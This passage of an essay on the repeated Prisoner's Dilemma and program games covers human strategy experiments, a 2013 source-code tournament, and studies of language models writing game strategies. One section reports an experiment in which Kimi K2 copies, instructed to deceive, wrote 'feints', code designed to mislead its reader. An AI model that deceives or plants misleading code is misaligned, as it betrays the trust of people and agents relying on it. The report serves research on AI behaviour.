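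Experience also depends on luck. The survey found that players were 12 percentage points more likely to open a match by cooperating if their last partner had done so, even though the new match was usually with a different partner. Players also cooperated more after a long match than after a short one. Groups that start near the edge of the basin can therefore drift in either direction.

### Strategies that people write down

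A cooperative move in the first round does not show how a player would respond to a defection. In *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore asked players to design strategies to play in their place, and found that this hardly changed the players' behavior. Two of the payoff tables were equivalent to those with 32 and 48 points for mutual cooperation in the earlier experiment. The shares below come from their survey, and the risk-dominance classification follows from the formula.

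| Points for mutual cooperation | Probability of continuing | Cooperation risk-dominant? | Always Defect | Grim or Tit for Tat | Suspicious Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | no | 53% | 11% | 14% |
| 32 | 0.75 | no | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| 32 | 0.90 | yes | 14% | 56% | 7% |
| 32 | 0.95 | yes | 22% | 31% | 0% |
| 48 | 0.50 | yes | 25% | 55% | 3% |
| 48 | 0.75 | yes | 12% | 65% | 0% |

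Always Defect was more common than Grim and Tit for Tat combined in both games where cooperation was not risk-dominant, and less common in the other four. This supports the criterion more strongly than first-round cooperation does, because the players chose strategies much like the two that the criterion compares. At most 8% of players in any game wrote a strategy that always cooperates. The game with a continuation probability of 0.95 fits least well, because nearly half of its players chose strategies outside the five most common, but it had only 36 players.

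Grim and Tit for Tat are compatible in the same way as DupocBot and TitForTatBot, since each cooperates with the other throughout the match. Players can therefore choose either one without coordinating. This no longer holds if a player might choose Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects first and then copies the other player's previous move. Its first defection makes Grim defect in every later round, and from the third round onwards both players defect. A player who is only being cautious in the first round can therefore lose all the benefits of cooperation. A program could avoid this by checking the other's code instead of opening with a defection.

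Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave players much more freedom. The 124 participants in the main treatment built their strategies from rules such as "if I defected and the other cooperated last round, cooperate with probability 70%". These rules allowed about 10¹⁵ different strategies. Participants played 60 matches, each with a 95% chance of continuing after every round.

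Most of the strategies involved some randomness. Even so, about 30% of the players wrote exactly Grim, Tit for Tat or Always Defect, and another 25% wrote something close to one of them. Players also moved towards these three over time. In further treatments, where rules could refer to earlier rounds as well, the same three strategies accounted for much of the data.

Nobody wrote Semi-Grim, but when Romero and Rosokha applied Breitmoser's statistical method to the moves these strategies produced, it identified Semi-Grim as one of the most popular strategies. This weakens the case for his alternative explanation and shows that inferring a strategy from moves alone can be unreliable. A program game avoids this problem because the players submit the strategy itself.

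Most of these strategies fall into a few simple types, as the Bonn students' programs do. But they respond only to past moves, so they are weak evidence about what prior to use for program games.

### A tournament with visible source code

In 2013 members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, held a tournament that came close to a program game. Each entrant submitted a function in the programming language Scheme that received the opponent's source code and returned "cooperate" or "defect". Every program played every other program once. A program that ran for more than ten seconds got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. The entrant with the highest total score won half a bitcoin.

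*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) lists 21 entries. Each program faced 20 opponents and got 1 point for mutual defection, so it would score 20 if everyone always defected. The top three programs scored 39, 38 and 36. All three ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. The winner defected 80% of the time, and the other two about half the time.

Chance explains part of this. Three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 28 and 26 in the official run. One reader ran the tournament another 100 times and published the average scores.

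| Program | Official score | Average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Defects against everyone except the CooperateBots | 33 | 37.1 |
| Simulates the opponent, but defected in every official match | 34 | 36.2 |
| Defects at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| Cooperates or defects with equal probability (two entries) | 38 and 36 | 32.0 and 32.5 |
| CooperateBot (three entries) | 24, 28 and 26 | 26.1 |

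Neither of the two programs with the highest averages earned its score by recognizing other cooperators. The first waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and score 0 instead of 1. The second was meant to cooperate with programs that simulated their opponents properly, but its author had expected many more such programs, and far more mutual cooperation, than there were.

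The rules let entrants describe their programs to each other but not copy code, and no program played its own copy, so a CliqueBot would never have met an identical program. Programs had to recognize each other by behaviour, which was harder and exposed them to programming errors. One entry, designed to cooperate with programs that would reciprocate, crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used a particular Scheme command.

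Several entrants also misjudged which programs others would submit. One submitted CooperateBot because the discussion beforehand had focused on enforcing cooperation. He guessed that the sophisticated programs would all cooperate with CooperateBot but might fail to cooperate with each other. This was a sensible way to look for a program compatible with many others, but too many opponents defected. Other entrants prepared for elaborate opponents, but most of the programs they faced were simple.

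A prior based on this field would not necessarily favour DupocBot. With the payoffs from the first section, DefectBot earns 3 against each of the three CooperateBots and DupocBot earns 2, so DefectBot gains a lead of 3 points. Each opponent that cooperates with DupocBot and defects against DefectBot is worth 2 points more to DupocBot. If the rest of the field treats the two alike, DupocBot needs two such opponents to come out ahead. The tournament suggests that an entrant could not count on there being even a few programs able to recognize DupocBot.

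However, the tournament is weak evidence against the classical criteria. A prize for first place rewards players for lowering their rivals' scores, but players in an ordinary program game gain nothing from doing that. The entrants were also new to the rules, and many barely knew the language they were writing in.

### Programs written by language models

Language models make programming skill less of an obstacle. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether 12 models could understand strategic code. They showed each model 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

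The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, accuracy fell only to 84%, so the model was not just recognizing famous strategies by name. The models were significantly less accurate on programs that randomize. For a program that relies on a language model to read its opponent, the error rates e and f from the section on reading costs measure how often such mistakes occur. Neither rate can be inferred from the overall accuracy, because it counts missed defectors and missed cooperators together and because the test programs were not written to deceive.

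Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other. They gave the copies one of three instructions:

- maximize your own payoff;
- maximize it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent;
- maximize it, using deception where this helps.

Each pairing played ten separate runs. In each run, both players wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds. The players then saw each other's code and wrote new programs, until each had written ten versions. The programs could also read their opponent's current code while playing.

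One of the games was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for a coin of their own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes a coin of that colour, so cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone.

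In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler with each version and settled on variants of Tit for Tat. They inspected the opponent's code most in the first version and much less afterwards. After the first version, only about 10% of programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. The players therefore still used what they had read, but they used it to write their next program instead of having the program read code during the match.

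The players thus turned a program game back into a repeated game, in which Tit for Tat loses the first round against a defector, though this loss is small over ten rounds. Two Tit for Tat programs earn 30 each, while Always Defect earns 14 against Tit for Tat. Against Always Defect, Tit for Tat earns 9 and another Always Defect earns 10. The deviation losses are therefore 16 from mutual Tit for Tat and 1 from mutual Always Defect, so Tit for Tat is better than Always Defect if the opponent chooses it with probability above 1/17. Payoff dominance and risk dominance both favour reciprocity here, so the experiment does not show which of them a language model would follow when they conflict.

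The instructions affected what kind of programs the players wrote, according to a classification by another language model, GPT-4o. Players told to avoid deception mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied the opponent's logic. Players told to deceive attempted exploitation most often, and only they regularly used feints, meaning code designed to mislead its reader. But they did not earn substantially more than their opponents, and all three types of player generally did best when paired with a player told to avoid deception.

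Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs to see which types of player would last. In the Coin Game, players told simply to maximize their payoff took over every mixed population. The Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable outcomes, all players non-deceptive or all deceptive, and the starting population determined which one occurred.

They describe these outcomes as approximate program equilibria, but their test is much weaker than the definition. It compares three instructions by the average payoff of the programs each produced, so a population can pass even if a program that no player wrote would earn more. The figures also come from a single model, and the researchers note that its training data may have contained many discussions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

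A language model can also search for a best reply directly. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have a model improve each player's program in turn while the opponent's code stays fixed, using the resulting payoffs and tests of whether the code runs. They report that the method solves several standard coordination games.

Taking turns removes much of the difficulty of choosing a program. If one player picks a version of CliqueBot and the other can read it before replying, the best reply is an exact copy, and neither then has a reason to change. The first program therefore determines the equilibrium, even if it was chosen arbitrarily. But if each player uses this method privately, replying to a guess about the other's program, they could still end up with different versions and defect on each other.
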